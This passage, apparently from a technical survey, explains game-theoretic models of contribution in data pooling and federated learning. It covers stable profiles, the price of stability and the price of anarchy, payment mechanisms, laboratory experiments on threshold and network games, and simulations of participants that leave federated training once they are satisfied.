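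Every network has at least one set of contributors that passes this test, namely the largest possible set of players with no links between them. If two unlinked non-contributors both depended only on the same contributor, we could replace that contributor with the two of them and get a larger set, which is impossible. The starting point matters in networks with more than one attracting set, which include about 32% of the ten-player networks.

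With whole units and one-way links, Huang and colleagues use the theory of kernels to show that there is at most one stable profile if every directed cycle in the network has odd length. They also show that making a one-way link mutual never destroys a stable profile of this kind, because non-contributors keep the help they had, and contributors gain none since no two of them were linked. The change can also create a stable profile. In the ring of three, if player 1 can also use player 2's unit, then player 2's unit is enough for everybody.

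This does not hold for profiles with partial contributions. In the linear ring, each player contributes half a unit. If all the links become mutual, each player has access to 1.5 units and can contribute less.

### Small steps in data pooling

In *Incentives in Federated Learning*, Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues give each participant in data pooling a payoff, the value of the model minus the cost of its data, instead of a requirement. In what they call best-response dynamics, all participants adjust their contributions at once, each in proportion to how much one more unit of data would raise its payoff, rather than jumping straight to their best choice.

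The convergence theorem has two conditions. Let Gij be the rate at which participant j's contribution changes participant i's gain from one more unit of its own. No Gij may exceed L in size, and G must satisfy xᵀGx ≤ −λ|x|² for some λ > 0. If the step size is λ/(n²L²) for n participants, the distance from equilibrium, measured by the remaining gains, falls below ε within

(2n²L²/λ²) log(initial gains/ε)

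steps. Asking for ten times the precision therefore adds only a fixed number of steps.

In the earlier group of four, suppose each player's gain from another unit is 1 minus its weighted sum, which leaves its best response unchanged. Then L = 1, λ = ½, and the step size is 1/32. Starting from zero, the players reach a precision of 0.01 in 66 steps, while the theorem's upper bound is about 680. They all move at once, and they converge because the steps are small. Players with requirements could use the same rule by adding data in proportion to their shortfall and removing it in proportion to their surplus.

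The condition on G also implies that there is only one equilibrium, so it excludes the simplest kind of data pooling, in which accuracy depends only on the total amount of data and every record costs everyone the same. In that case, any split of the equilibrium total among the participants is also an equilibrium. Murhekar and colleagues state that their theorem applies to accuracy formulas of this type, but that holds only if each additional record costs more than the last. Their experiments charge every participant a constant 0.005 per record, so the theorem does not cover them. The dynamics may still converge, but to a split that depends on where the participants started.

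Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*, point out that contributions and the model change at the same time in practice. A hospital, for example, decides how much data to use while the shared model is still improving. In each training round of their algorithm, every participant adjusts its contribution by one small step and the server updates the model by one step. They prove that this converges to a Nash equilibrium under conditions like those of Murhekar and colleagues, plus limits on how strongly the model affects the gain from contributing and how strongly contributions affect the gain from changing the model.

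### A jump from low to high effort

When participants' best responses rise with others' effort, a small change in incentives can move a group from one extreme to the other. Liu, Wang and Zuazua (2026), in *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning*, study participants who choose how much to train on their own data in each round. The server pays a price per unit of effort equal to a reward factor λ times the participants' average effort, so each participant earns more per unit when the others work harder. Each participant's cost rises with the square of their effort.

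In their two-player example, each player's effort s must be between 1 and 5, and its cost is s². Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero shows that player 1's best response is player 2's effort multiplied by

λ / (2(2 − λ)),

unless that falls outside the permitted range. The multiplier is exactly 1 when λ = 4/3. Each player then wants to match the other, so every common effort from 1 to 5 is an equilibrium.

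| Reward factor λ | Multiplier | Equilibrium effort of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 4/3 | 1 | anything from 1 to 5 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Raising the reward factor from 1.3 to 1.4 therefore moves both players from the least effort to the most. If they start at 1 each and the server sets λ = 1.5, their successive responses are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and 5. If they start at 5 each and λ = 1.2, each response is a quarter lower than the last until they reach 1.

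Liu and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for any number of participants with different costs. The equilibrium is unique for every λ except possibly one critical value, where there may be a continuum of equilibria. Average effort jumps as λ passes this value. In a simulation of a thousand participants whose costs differ by up to a factor of two, the jump comes at a reward factor of about 2.9. This game also has a potential. If λ is below a second, higher limit and not at the critical value, players who take turns adjusting their effort converge to the unique equilibrium.

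The jump depends on the limits on effort. Without a maximum, the players in the example would raise their efforts forever once λ passed 4/3, just as two transmitters keep raising their power when their signal targets are too high. Raising the reward factor increases effort only a little while the factor is well below the critical value, but a small increase near that value can have a very large effect. To aim for the critical value, the server would need to know the participants' costs, which determine it.

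## What stable profiles cost, and who pays

A group in a stable profile may contribute far more than it needs to. The price of stability measures this excess as the smallest total contribution in any stable profile divided by the smallest total in any feasible profile. The price of anarchy instead divides the largest total in any stable profile by that same smallest feasible total. Neither ratio can be below 1, because every stable profile is feasible.

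For the three neighbours in a row who share tools, the price of stability is 1, because the middle neighbour can serve everybody with one unit. The price of anarchy is 2, because it is also stable for the two at the ends to contribute one unit each. A price of stability of 1 means that some stable profile has the smallest possible total contribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will stay in that profile.

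In several of the earlier games, requiring stability does not raise the minimum total contribution. Adding the two hospitals' requirements gives 1.5(θ1 + θ2) ≥ 2, so every feasible profile totals at least 4/3, which is the total in their stable profile. Every stable way of paying for the footbridge raises exactly 12. In the transmitter game, the least feasible profile is stable, so the price of stability is always 1.

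With linear benefits, the price of anarchy is at most k for k players if each player's weight on its own contribution is 1 and its weights on others' contributions are between 0 and 1. In a stable profile, no player contributes more than its requirement μi, so the total is at most k times the highest requirement. In any feasible profile, the total is at least the highest requirement, because each unit contributed adds at most 1 to any player's benefit.

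### The flower

Blum and colleagues use a flower-shaped example, in which one central player overlaps with many outer players, to show how large the price of stability can become. Suppose there are 100 outer players in ten groups of ten, and each player's cases fall into 100 equally common types. The central player shares ten types with each group. Every outer player in a group has those ten types, plus 90 that nobody else has.

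Count a player's own record as 1. A record from someone with whom it shares ten of its 100 types is then worth 0.1, and a record from anyone else is worth nothing. Writing θ0 for the central player's contribution, the benefits are

u0 = θ0 + 0.1 × (the total from all 100 outer players),

ui = θi + 0.1 × (θ0 + the total from the other nine in player i's group),

and every requirement is 1.

The central player could meet everyone's needs by contributing 10 units. No feasible profile has a smaller total contribution, because the outer players need 100 units of benefit between them, and each unit contributed gives them 10 if it comes from the central player but only 1.9 if it comes from an outer player.

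The central player contributes nothing in a stable profile. If it contributed anything, its benefit would have to be exactly 1, so it would contribute at most 1 unit and the outer players at most 10 in total. These contributions would give the outer players at most 29 units of benefit, far short of the 100 they need. Each outer group therefore has to provide its own benefit, with each member contributing 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

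| Profile | Central player gives | Each outer player gives | Total | Central player's benefit | Each outer player's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest feasible | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Stable | 0 | 0.526 | 52.6 | 5.26 | 1 |

This is the only stable profile, so the prices of stability and anarchy are both about 5.3.

This happens because the most useful contributor is also the most easily satisfied. The central player shares types with everyone, so its records help everyone and everyone's records help it. It ends up with more than five times the benefit it needs and has no reason to add to it.

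The loss grows with the number of players. With b outer players in √b groups and weights of 1/√b, the central player could serve everybody with √b units, but in the stable profile the outer players contribute b/(2 − 1/√b) units in total. That is slightly more than √b/2 times as much, or about 50 times as much for 10,000 outer players. Blum and colleagues use this to prove that the price of stability can be at least proportional to the square root of the number of players, which does not rule out games with a greater loss.

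They prove the same result for accuracy under random coverage. With 100 outer players, 11 records from the central player would be enough, but the outer players draw about 53 in the stable profile. But this version's accuracy target is only 0.505, barely better than guessing. The central player never sees 90 of an outer player's 100 types, so its records could not raise that player's accuracy above 0.55. At a demanding target, the outer players would have to do most of the sampling in any case.

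### Why nobody moves to the cheaper profile

Total contributions in a stable profile can be five times as high as necessary, even though no group of players can cut their contributions together and still meet their requirements. Reaching the lower total would require one player to contribute more. A hundred players would each contribute about half a unit less, but the central player would go from contributing nothing to contributing 10 units.

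The outer players could afford to compensate the central player. If each paid it the cost of 0.1 units, the payments would cover its 10 units, and each outer player would still save the cost of more than 0.4 units. But outer players could free ride on these payments too. If one refused to pay and the central player contributed 9.9 units in response, the refuser would fall short by only 0.01 units, which it could make up itself for a tenth of the payment. To prevent this, the outer players would need a contract that binds them all or an organiser who can collect the money.

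### When the stable profile is the cheapest

Blum and colleagues also prove that a stable profile in which everyone contributes has the lowest cost of any feasible profile if benefits are linear, the weight table W is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and all players have the same requirement μ.

The proof uses linear-programming duality, which finds a lower limit on a total by putting weights on the requirements. Each player i's benefit gets a nonnegative weight yi, and the weights are chosen so that a unit contributed by any player adds at most 1 to the weighted sum of benefits. In any feasible profile, this weighted sum is therefore no more than the total contribution. It is also at least y1μ + ... + ykμ, because each player's benefit is at least μ. So the total contribution in every feasible profile is at least y1μ + ... + ykμ.

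Now let θ be a stable profile in which everyone contributes, and set yi = θi/μ. A unit from player j earns

W1jθ1/μ + ... + Wkjθk/μ.

Since W is symmetric, this is player j's own benefit in the stable profile, divided by μ. That benefit is exactly μ, because player j would otherwise cut its contribution. Every unit therefore has a value of 1, and the lower limit is θ1 + ... + θk, so no feasible profile can have a smaller total than θ.

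This argument uses symmetry and equal requirements but not positive semidefiniteness. The two programmers who each need θi + 1.5θj ≥ 1 have weights that are not positive semidefinite. Their stable profile (0.4, 0.4) still has the lowest total, 0.8, although it is not attracting.

The same prices also bound the loss when some players contribute nothing. If requirements are 1, a unit from a non-contributor is worth 1 plus that player's surplus at these prices, the surplus being the amount by which its benefit exceeds its requirement. The stable total therefore exceeds the smallest possible total by at most the sum, over the non-contributors, of each player's surplus times its contribution in the profile with the smallest total. In the flower, the central player has a surplus of 4.26 and would give 10 units in that profile, so the bound is 42.6, which equals the actual excess.

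Blum and colleagues show that, for symmetric positive semidefinite weights and equal requirements, the contributors in the stable profile with the least total effort use no more than they would need to meet their own requirements without the non-contributors. The flower's outer players, for example, need at least 52.6 units to meet their own requirements. Any other division of the same total among the contributors that meets their requirements is also stable for the whole group.

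Everyone contributes if own weights are 1 and each player's weights on the others add up to less than 1. The others each contribute at most μ, so no player can rely on them entirely. The two hospitals meet this condition, but the flower's central player, whose weights on the others add up to 10, does not.

Without symmetry, a stable profile can be wasteful even if everyone contributes. Suppose that

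u1 = θ1 + 0.9θ3, u2 = θ2 + 0.9θ3 and u3 = θ3,

with requirements of 1. Player 3 contributes 1 unit, so players 1 and 2 contribute 0.1 each and the total is 1.2. But 1.11 units from player 3 alone would serve all three. Player 3 would have to add 0.11 to save the others 0.2, and it gets nothing in return.

The loss can be much larger with more players. If 100 players each depended on player 3 in this way with a weight of ½, each would contribute half a unit and the stable total would be 51, while 2 units from player 3 would be enough. With this kind of one-way help, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of players, not to its square root.

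Equal requirements matter too. Suppose a central player and each of two outer players help each other with weight 0.6, but the outer players do not help one another. Each outer player needs 1 and the central player needs 1.34. In the stable profile, the central player gives 0.5 and each outer player gives 0.7, for a total of 1.9, although about 1.67 from the central player alone would meet everyone's requirements.

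### Alice and Bob

With linear benefits and weights of at most 1, two players in a stable profile contribute at most twice what they need to. Procaccia and colleagues show that no such limit holds for accuracy targets.

In one example, Alice and Bob each see two types of case. Type A makes up 98% of Alice's cases and 2% of Bob's, and type B the reverse. Each wants a model that, with a probability of at least 95%, is wrong on no more than 1% of their own cases, so each needs the pooled records to include both types. If they draw one record each, they get both types about 96% of the time. This profile is stable and uses two records. But it is also stable for Bob to draw nothing and for Alice to draw 149 records, enough to give her at least a 95% chance of seeing her own rare type. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 74, and it grows without limit as the rare type becomes rarer.

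The price of stability in that example is 1. Procaccia and colleagues give a different example in which even the stable profile with the fewest samples uses more than necessary. Alice sees n equally common conditions and knows that at most one is dangerous. Bob occasionally sees a case that is dangerous exactly when one of Alice's conditions is, but so rarely that he reaches his target even if the model gets that case wrong. He therefore draws no samples, and Alice has to see all n conditions to be sure that none is dangerous.

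If Bob sampled until he saw his rare case, a harmless result would clear all of Alice's conditions at once, and a dangerous one would leave her with only one condition to find. Like the flower's central player, Bob has useful information that he doesn't need himself.

The ratio between the two totals grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of n. Let δ be the chance of failure that Alice and Bob accept. Alice alone needs about n ln(n/δ) records, and the joint plan needs at most about 3n ln(1/δ). With δ = 5% and 100 conditions, the joint plan would take about 900 records, more than the roughly 750 Alice needs alone. Even with a million conditions, Alice alone draws less than twice as many records as the joint plan requires. In practice, the first example, in which the players end up in the wrong stable profile, is more alarming.

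### Whole units on a network

Deligkas and colleagues measure the loss when each player contributes one unit or nothing and each contributor can help at most k others. Here k no longer denotes the number of players.

If there are n players, at least n/(k + 1) of them must contribute, since each contributor serves itself and at most k others. At most n can contribute in a stable profile, so the price of anarchy is at most k + 1. A group can come close to this limit if every contributor helps the same people. Suppose 30 players could all help each other, but each contributor may help only two. If 28 players contribute and all help the remaining two, the profile is stable because no contributor receives any help, even though ten contributors could serve everyone.

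The price of stability is almost as high. Deligkas and colleagues prove that it lies between k and k + 1/(k + 1) for networks that have a stable profile, and they conjecture that it is exactly k.

The lower limit comes from a branching network. Suppose one player at the top can help ten others, each of whom can help ten more. Nobody helps the top player, so it contributes, which serves the ten in the middle. They then have no reason to contribute, so the 100 players at the bottom each have to contribute for themselves, for a total of 101 units. If the ten in the middle contributed anyway, 11 units would serve everybody. The ratio is about 9.2, and it approaches 10 as the network gains levels.

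When k = 1, the price of stability is exactly 1 if a stable profile exists. This is no longer guaranteed when players randomise. Deligkas and colleagues find that the mixed price of stability is k + 1 for every k, including 1, counting both the cost of contributing and the loss from going without. A ring with an odd number of players shows why, since the players gain nothing from sharing in their mixed equilibrium, although contributions from just over half of them could serve everyone.

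### Envy

So far we have looked at how much a group contributes in total, but players may also care how their own contribution compares with other people's. Blum and colleagues call a feasible profile envy-free if no player could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still meet their own requirement.

If larger contributions never hurt, every game with a feasible profile also has an envy-free one. Raising everybody in a feasible profile to the highest contribution in it removes envy, because nobody then contributes less than anybody else. The resulting profile is rarely stable, because players who have more benefit than they need would cut back. At (1, 1), for example, neither hospital envies the other, but both want to contribute less.

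In the flower, the envy-free profile with the smallest total contribution has all 101 players contributing half a unit each. The total is 50.5, almost as much as in the stable profile. If the central player contributed more than the others, it would envy them, because it could swap contributions with any of them and still meet its requirement.

For linear benefits, a stable profile is envy-free whenever every player values its own contribution more than anyone else's, Wii > Wij. Suppose player i contributes more than player j in a stable profile. Player i's benefit is then exactly its requirement. If the two swapped, player i's benefit would change by

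(θi − θj)(Wij − Wii),

which is negative, so player i would fall short.

The result fails when another player's records are worth as much as one's own. In the earlier example of three hospitals with interchangeable records, the hospital with the highest requirement collects every record. It envies the other two, because swapping contributions with either would leave the total unchanged.

Envy-freeness is a narrow idea of fairness. The flower's stable profile is envy-free even though the central player contributes nothing and benefits most, because an outer player who swapped with it would miss the requirement. The definition doesn't cover whether the outer player resents the arrangement.

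### Paying contributors

An organiser with money can support the cheap profile. In the scheme of Procaccia and colleagues, each participant reports how common each type of case is among its own cases. A planner works out how many records everyone should contribute, then pays each participant the full cost of its records plus or minus a fixed amount. A participant's payoff is the value of meeting its target, adjusted by the fixed amount, however many records it contributes. It cannot gain by misreporting its cases, and a false report could make it miss its target.

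In the flower, the planner could ask the central player for 10 units, pay for them, and charge each outer player the cost of 0.1 units. Everyone would be at least as well off as in the stable profile. If the planner also charged the central player an equal share, that player would prefer the stable profile, where it pays nothing.

The scheme needs a planner who knows what a record costs each participant and can check that the promised records arrive. A participant's charge must not depend on its own report, since that would give it a reason to lie. The charges may therefore not cover the payments, and someone else would have to make up the difference. Finding the cheapest profile is NP-hard, so the planner cannot expect to do it quickly, but a linear program gives an approximation. Procaccia and colleagues show that, for two participants and under some conditions on the approximation, no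 other payment rule based only on the computed contributions makes honest reporting each participant's best choice.

### Grading what participants receive

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a mechanism without payments, in which the server gives participants a better or worse model depending on how much they contribute. Participants who contribute no more than they would alone get a model trained only on their own data. Beyond that point, each extra record raises the accuracy of their model by slightly more than the record costs, until they receive the model trained on everyone's data. In equilibrium everyone contributes enough to get this full model, so the server never has to give anyone a worse one.

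The participants here have no fixed requirement and maximise accuracy minus cost. The results can be compared using one of the paper's accuracy formulas. Suppose m records give an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√m, each record costs 0.001, and 100 participants have interchangeable data.

| Arrangement | Records per participant | Accuracy | Payoff per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains alone | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
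| Everyone gets the pooled model | 1 on average | 0.75 | 0.75 on average |
| Graded accuracy | 288 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Highest total payoff | 21.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

When everyone gets the pooled model whatever they contribute, the whole group collects only the 100 records that one participant would have collected alone. Grading the model by contribution raises the total to about 28,800, but the participants end up with exactly the payoff they would get alone, which is less than under free pooling. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this is true in general, because the scheme uses the entire gain from cooperation to extract more data. That may suit a regulator who wants safer self-driving cars, since passengers benefit from the extra accuracy, but the companies that collect the data gain nothing over working alone.

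The scheme assumes that data are interchangeable and that the server knows or can verify each participant's costs. Karimireddy and colleagues extend it to private costs, where the server has to accept less data to give participants a reason to report their costs honestly. If the problem is too expensive for any participant to tackle alone, the scheme can still collect data, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing.

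The exchange rule from the section on rising responses also ties what players receive to what they give. For the two hospitals in that section, it divided the work more evenly but left the total unchanged.

### Payments that add up to zero

Participants can reach the outcome in the last row of the table if they pay each other. In Murhekar and colleagues' scheme, a participant whose cost exceeds the average cost of the others receives a fraction β of the difference, and a participant whose cost is below that average pays the same fraction of the difference. The payments always add up to zero.

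If all n participants have the same cost per record, the right fraction is β = 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 participants. Everybody then pays 1/n of the group's total cost, no matter who collects the records. An extra record costs its collector only 1/n of its price, so participants keep collecting until the value of another record to the whole group equals its cost, which happens at about 2,150 records in the example.

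Costs must be linear and publicly known, and accuracy must depend only on the total number of records. If costs differ, Murhekar and colleagues guarantee the best result only when everyone contributes in equilibrium, and even then it is best only among profiles in which everyone contributes.

Alkarmi and colleagues allow participants to value each other's data differently. They adapt the externality mechanism from the economics of public goods. Participants propose contributions and prices for one another's data. In equilibrium, each gets back the cost of its own records and pays a tax on the data it benefits from, at a rate equal to what one more unit is worth to it. The payments add up to zero, and every equilibrium maximizes the total payoff. If nobody's data harms anyone and everyone contributes some but not all of its data, no participant does worse than it would alone. The scheme also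 requires each participant's data to be useful to at least three participants, including itself.

Alkarmi and colleagues compare it with payments based on the Shapley value, a standard measure of fair shares. The Shapley value averages what a participant's data would add to the group's total accuracy over every order in which the participants could have joined. Some of these orders put the participant in a small group, where data is scarce and another record is worth more than it is in the full group. Participants therefore collect too much, and the paper proves that the total payoff is never at its maximum when everyone contributes some data but less than its full supply. When participants' data differ, some may do worse than they would alone.

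The externality mechanism avoids this waste but distributes the gains less evenly. In one three-participant example, one participant's benefit after payments was 80% of its Shapley share and another's was 139%.

Both results depend on diminishing returns, so neither covers players whose payoff jumps when they reach a hard target. Those players can either rely on a planner, who may need outside money, or accept the stable profile they reach on their own.

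## Tests with people and with learning systems

In laboratory experiments, groups of people often come near a profile where nobody can contribute less and still meet their target, but few stay at one unless each person has only two options. Those that do stay are usually at an attracting profile, even if a cheaper stable one exists. Machine-learning researchers have run narrower tests with simulated participants, which can show whether a participant could contribute less and still meet its target, but not whether a real one would.

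### Paying for a threshold

In the laboratory version of the footbridge, each member of a group has some money to put towards a shared good, which the group gets only if contributions reach a threshold. Any exact split of the cost that nobody finds too expensive is an equilibrium, yet groups typically reach the threshold only about 40 to 60 percent of the time. They reach a stable profile less often, because some groups contribute more than the threshold, and then someone could have paid less without losing the good.

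In *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (2000) combined the results of earlier experiments and then ran their own. They compared games with low, medium and high step returns, where the step return is the good's total value to the group divided by the threshold. For the footbridge, which costs 12 and is worth 20 in total to the neighbours, the step return is about 1.67. Croson and Marks found that people contribute more when the step return is higher.

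The list of equilibria does not explain this. If the bridge were worth 8 to each neighbour, 375 of the 455 whole-unit splits would be Nash equilibria instead of 125, but the neighbours would still pay exactly 12 in total in each. Nobody paying would also still be an equilibrium.

Risk is a better explanation. Suppose a neighbour values the bridge at v and believes that the other three will give 9 between them with probability p, and less otherwise. Paying 3 then gives an expected payoff of vp − 3, compared with 0 for paying nothing. So paying is worthwhile only if p is above 3/v, which is 60% when the bridge is worth 5 and 37.5% when it is worth 8.

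With a refund, the same neighbour gets (v − 3)p, which is positive however small p is, so the refund removes the fear of paying for nothing. It does not settle how much each neighbour should pay. A neighbour who expects the others to give 10 would rather pay 2 than 3, and if all four do this the total falls short. In an article on charitable fund-raising, List and Lucking-Riley (2002) report a theoretical result that, with a refund, every equilibrium that passes a stricter test than Nash's provides the good efficiently. This rules out outcomes such as (2, 2, 2, 2), in which the bridge is not built. Real groups still have to find one of the many remaining equilibria, and different people prefer different splits.

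### Groups of four on a network

In *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011) tested the game of Bramoullé and Kranton, in which a neighbour's contribution is worth as much as one's own. They recruited 300 people, mostly students in Utrecht, and put them in groups of four. Four people can form six connected networks, and each group played 20 rounds on each of two or four of them, with the same partners and positions throughout. In every round, the players chose an amount between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and then saw what everyone had contributed and earned. The players earned €17.63 on average, including winnings from a separate lottery.

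A player's payoff in points was 72.13 × ln(1 + T) − 36.07 × its own contribution, where T is the total that it and its neighbours contributed. Its best response was therefore to bring T up to 1, or to give nothing if its neighbours had already contributed that much. Players who each required a total of one unit would respond the same way.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel left out the first five rounds on each network as practice. In the remaining rounds, all four players were at an exact equilibrium 2.4% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for random choices. If each player may be off by up to 0.1, the figure rises to 5.4%. They also counted how often a group settled, that is, stayed at the same equilibrium for at least three rounds. In the table, an equilibrium is attracting if every non-contributor has at least two neighbours who each contribute a full unit.

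| Network | Has an attracting equilibrium? | Rounds at an exact equilibrium | Rounds within 0.1 of one | Times a group settled within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a centre and three outer players) | yes | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4 |
| Ring | yes | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2 |
| Ring with one diagonal link | yes | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1 |
| Row | no | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0 |
| Triangle with a fourth player attached | no | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1 |
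| Everyone linked | no | 5.4% | 16.0% | 1 |

Seven of the nine cases in the last column were at attracting equilibria. With exact equilibria there were only five cases, all at attracting ones. When everyone is linked, any split of one unit is an equilibrium, so groups often reached one but rarely stayed there for a second round. The theory of attracting profiles therefore predicts fairly well where a group will settle if it settles, but few did. Only four of the 224 sequences of 20 rounds ended with a group settled within 0.1 of an equilibrium.

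In the star network, the centre could serve everyone by contributing one unit, and that profile is stable. It is also stable for each of the three outer players to contribute a unit, and only this three-unit profile is attracting. Groups reached the three-unit profile in 4.7% of rounds and never reached the one-unit profile. On average the outer players gave 0.56 and the centre 0.34, and the centre earned about 66 points a round while each outer player earned 24.

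Individual players followed their best responses only loosely. Exact best responses to what the neighbours had given in the previous round made up 15.7% of contributions, though picking one of the 101 amounts at random would match about 1% of the time. Counting contributions within 0.1 of the best response raises the figure to 27.1%, but a random pick could then match up to about a fifth of the time.

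Mistakes cost the players almost nothing. A player whose neighbours give nothing earns 13.93 points by contributing 1 and 13.83 by contributing 0.9. At 0.6 cents per point, the difference is less than a tenth of a cent.

The players could also earn more away from equilibrium. When everyone is linked, each player earns about 41 points at equilibrium but would earn 80 if all four contributed a full unit. Groups on this network averaged more than 50 points in the first round and fell below 35 by the last, so they began by giving more than their best responses and ended up worse off than at equilibrium. Players with fixed requirements would gain nothing by jointly contributing more, so they might settle more readily than these groups did.

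Rosenkranz and Weitzel repeated the ring and the fully linked network with 40 rounds, but the extra time did little to help groups settle at an equilibrium. Only one group on each network did so, for three rounds on the ring and five on the fully linked network. More groups kept contributions high together.

### Contributing one unit or nothing

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, found far more equilibrium play in a simpler game. Students at the University of Innsbruck played in groups of five for 40 rounds, each contributing one unit or nothing. A player earned 100 points if they or a neighbour contributed, and contributing cost 50 points. Students earned about €16 on average, including €5 for turning up.

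In the treatment closest to the theory, 40 people knew the whole network and their own position in it. Charness and colleagues regrouped them in every round and drew one of three networks at random. One of these was a row of five players, A to E. The outcome is stable if only A, C and E contribute, or if only B and E do. The group earns 400 points in total with two contributors and 350 with three.

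The players nonetheless tended to choose the profile with three contributors in all three networks. Individual choices matched it 87.6% of the time, and no other equilibrium had any support. All five players matched it in 52.5% of cases, and this share rose from 36.9% in the first 20 rounds to 68.1% in the last 20. Independent mistakes would produce about the same gap between the individual and group figures, since 0.876 to the fifth power is 0.52.

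To see why the profile with two contributors, B and E, would not last, suppose B stops. A, B and C all fall short. If A and C both start contributing, B no longer needs to, and the group has moved to the profile with three contributors. But if A, C and E are contributing and one of them stops, only that player falls short, so only that player has a reason to change. The same reasoning holds in one of the other networks. In the third, D depends on E alone, so D might start contributing if E stopped, but the group would still have three contributors.

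This group-level success rate is more than 20 times the 2.4% that Rosenkranz and Weitzel found, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Players in Innsbruck had two options instead of 101, and a wrong choice usually lost them 50 points. They also changed partners constantly, which made it hard to reach an understanding to give more. People who reached a stable profile mostly reached one that would survive a mistake, and in both the star and the row of five this was not the cheapest stable profile.

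Charness and colleagues also ran a version in which players knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. Theory then predicts a single equilibrium in which everyone with the same number of neighbours acts alike and those with few neighbours contribute. Between 84% and 88% of choices matched this prediction, depending on how likely each network was. Players with one neighbour contributed more than 90% of the time, while those with three contributed at most about 10% of the time.

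Uncertainty did more harm when responses rose with others' contributions. In another treatment, a player who stayed out earned 50 points, and a player who took part earned 33.33 for each neighbour who also did, so taking part earned more only with at least two participating neighbours. In one network, three players were all linked to each other and could each earn 66.67 by taking part together, but everyone staying out was also an equilibrium. When they knew which network they were in, these three took part 74% of the time. When players knew only that this network had an 80% chance, those with two neighbours took part 31% of the time and those with three 51%.

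In later experiments with networks of five and 20 people, the same researchers found that groups reached the better equilibrium more often when the network had more links and when a player's neighbours were also linked to each other.

### How much simulated participants could cut

In machine learning, Blum and colleagues measured how far a participant could cut its data and still reach its target. They gave each of four simulated participants 2,000 images of handwritten characters, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. Two participants had only or mostly images that are hard to learn from, and the other two had only or mostly easier ones. The shared model started at about 55% accuracy, and each participant required 70% on its own 400 test images.

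Under federated averaging, all four participants contribute at the same rate. When they all used their full data, every one of them reached 70% by the tenth pass through the data in all 100 runs. Blum and colleagues then had one participant, chosen at random, use only a quarter of its training images, and it still had a 94% chance of reaching its target. Working alone, no participant reached 70% with half its images or fewer, so the participant that cut back was relying on the others' data. Full contributions were therefore feasible but far from stable.

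They compared this with a method called MW-FED. In each round, the server draws a fixed number of images but gives more weight to participants still short of their targets, so those that have met their targets supply a smaller share. Under MW-FED, a participant that cut to a quarter of its images reached its target only 45% of the time.

Participants can cut less under MW-FED than under federated averaging, but MW-FED's allocation is probably not stable either. A participant that drops three-quarters of its images still succeeds nearly half the time, so dropping only a few would probably carry little risk. How much it can drop also depends on the chance of success it needs. A participant that wanted a 90% chance could cut to a quarter of its images under federated averaging but not under MW-FED.

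The test changed one participant's data at a time, so it does not measure how much all four could spare together. More importantly, no participant decided to cut, because Blum and colleagues set the amounts. They showed that equal contributions leave room for a cut, but not that a hospital would discover it. A hospital would have to guess what the others were contributing or train the model several times to find out.

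Procaccia and colleagues have since repeated their handwriting test with text, training models to predict the next character in lines spoken by Hamlet and by Iago and treating each role as a participant. As in the handwriting test, a participant's results improved as more of the data came from its own role. A group may therefore need more than one extra record to make up for each one a participant withholds.

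They also searched for the cheapest sufficient contributions and compared them with those their planner would request, using small sets of 5 to 50 candidate models for recognising handwriting. The planner's requests totalled between 1.67 and 4.24 times as many images as necessary. Under their payment scheme, participants would have no reason to contribute less, but someone would have to pay for the extra images. The comparison concerns total cost, and they did not test whether individual participants could have met their targets by contributing less.

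### Participants that leave once satisfied

A participant in federated learning can also leave during training. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, simulated participants that leave for good as soon as the current model is accurate enough on their own data. The shared task was to sort small photographs into ten classes, and the participants' data differed greatly. Average accuracy peaked at about 46% before anyone left and had fallen to about 22% after 500 iterations.

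Han and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times for each of several targets and mixtures of data. Accuracy almost always fell as the target became easier to meet, because more participants left. The researchers set the rule for leaving themselves, so the results measure how much departures would reduce accuracy, not how often real participants would leave.

The rule follows from a simple payoff. Each participant gains a fixed amount from a model that meets its target and loses a small amount for each round it joins, so it does best to leave once it has such a model. Unlike a player that cuts its contribution too far in a contribution game, a participant that leaves keeps its model, so later damage to the shared model doesn't affect it.

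In one of their examples, a model consists of two numbers, (a, b). Participant 1's loss is the size of b, and participant 2's is the size of a − b, so both have zero loss at (0, 0). Suppose training starts at (1, 1). Participant 2 already has zero loss and leaves. Training on participant 1's data alone only moves b towards zero, so it ends at (1, 0). Participant 1 now has zero loss, but participant 2 would have a loss of 1. Both participants have at some point received a model that suits them, but the server wanted one model that works for everybody and did not get it.

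Participant 2's early departure does no harm if any model that satisfies participant 1 would also satisfy participant 2. But Han and colleagues prove that departures will cause any method that weights all participants' updates equally, as federated averaging does, to fail on some problems.

Han and colleagues' own method, ADA-GD, keeps participants from leaving by delaying when any of them is satisfied. In each round, the server predicts which participants are about to reach their targets. It then changes the model only in directions that, to a first approximation, reduce the other participants' losses and leave theirs unchanged. Training stops when everyone is close to their target. Han and colleagues prove that nobody leaves and that the final model is nearly good enough on average, provided that a single model can suit everyone perfectly, the losses are smooth and convex, and the participants'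 data pull the model in sufficiently different directions. They give no estimate of how long training takes.

One experiment tested ADA-GD with two participants and two classes of photographs. Under federated averaging, one participant left at about the 130th iteration, and the final model was less accurate. Under ADA-GD, both stayed and the model kept improving. However, ADA-GD relies on participants to report their own losses, so one that overstated its loss could receive a satisfactory model early and leave with it.
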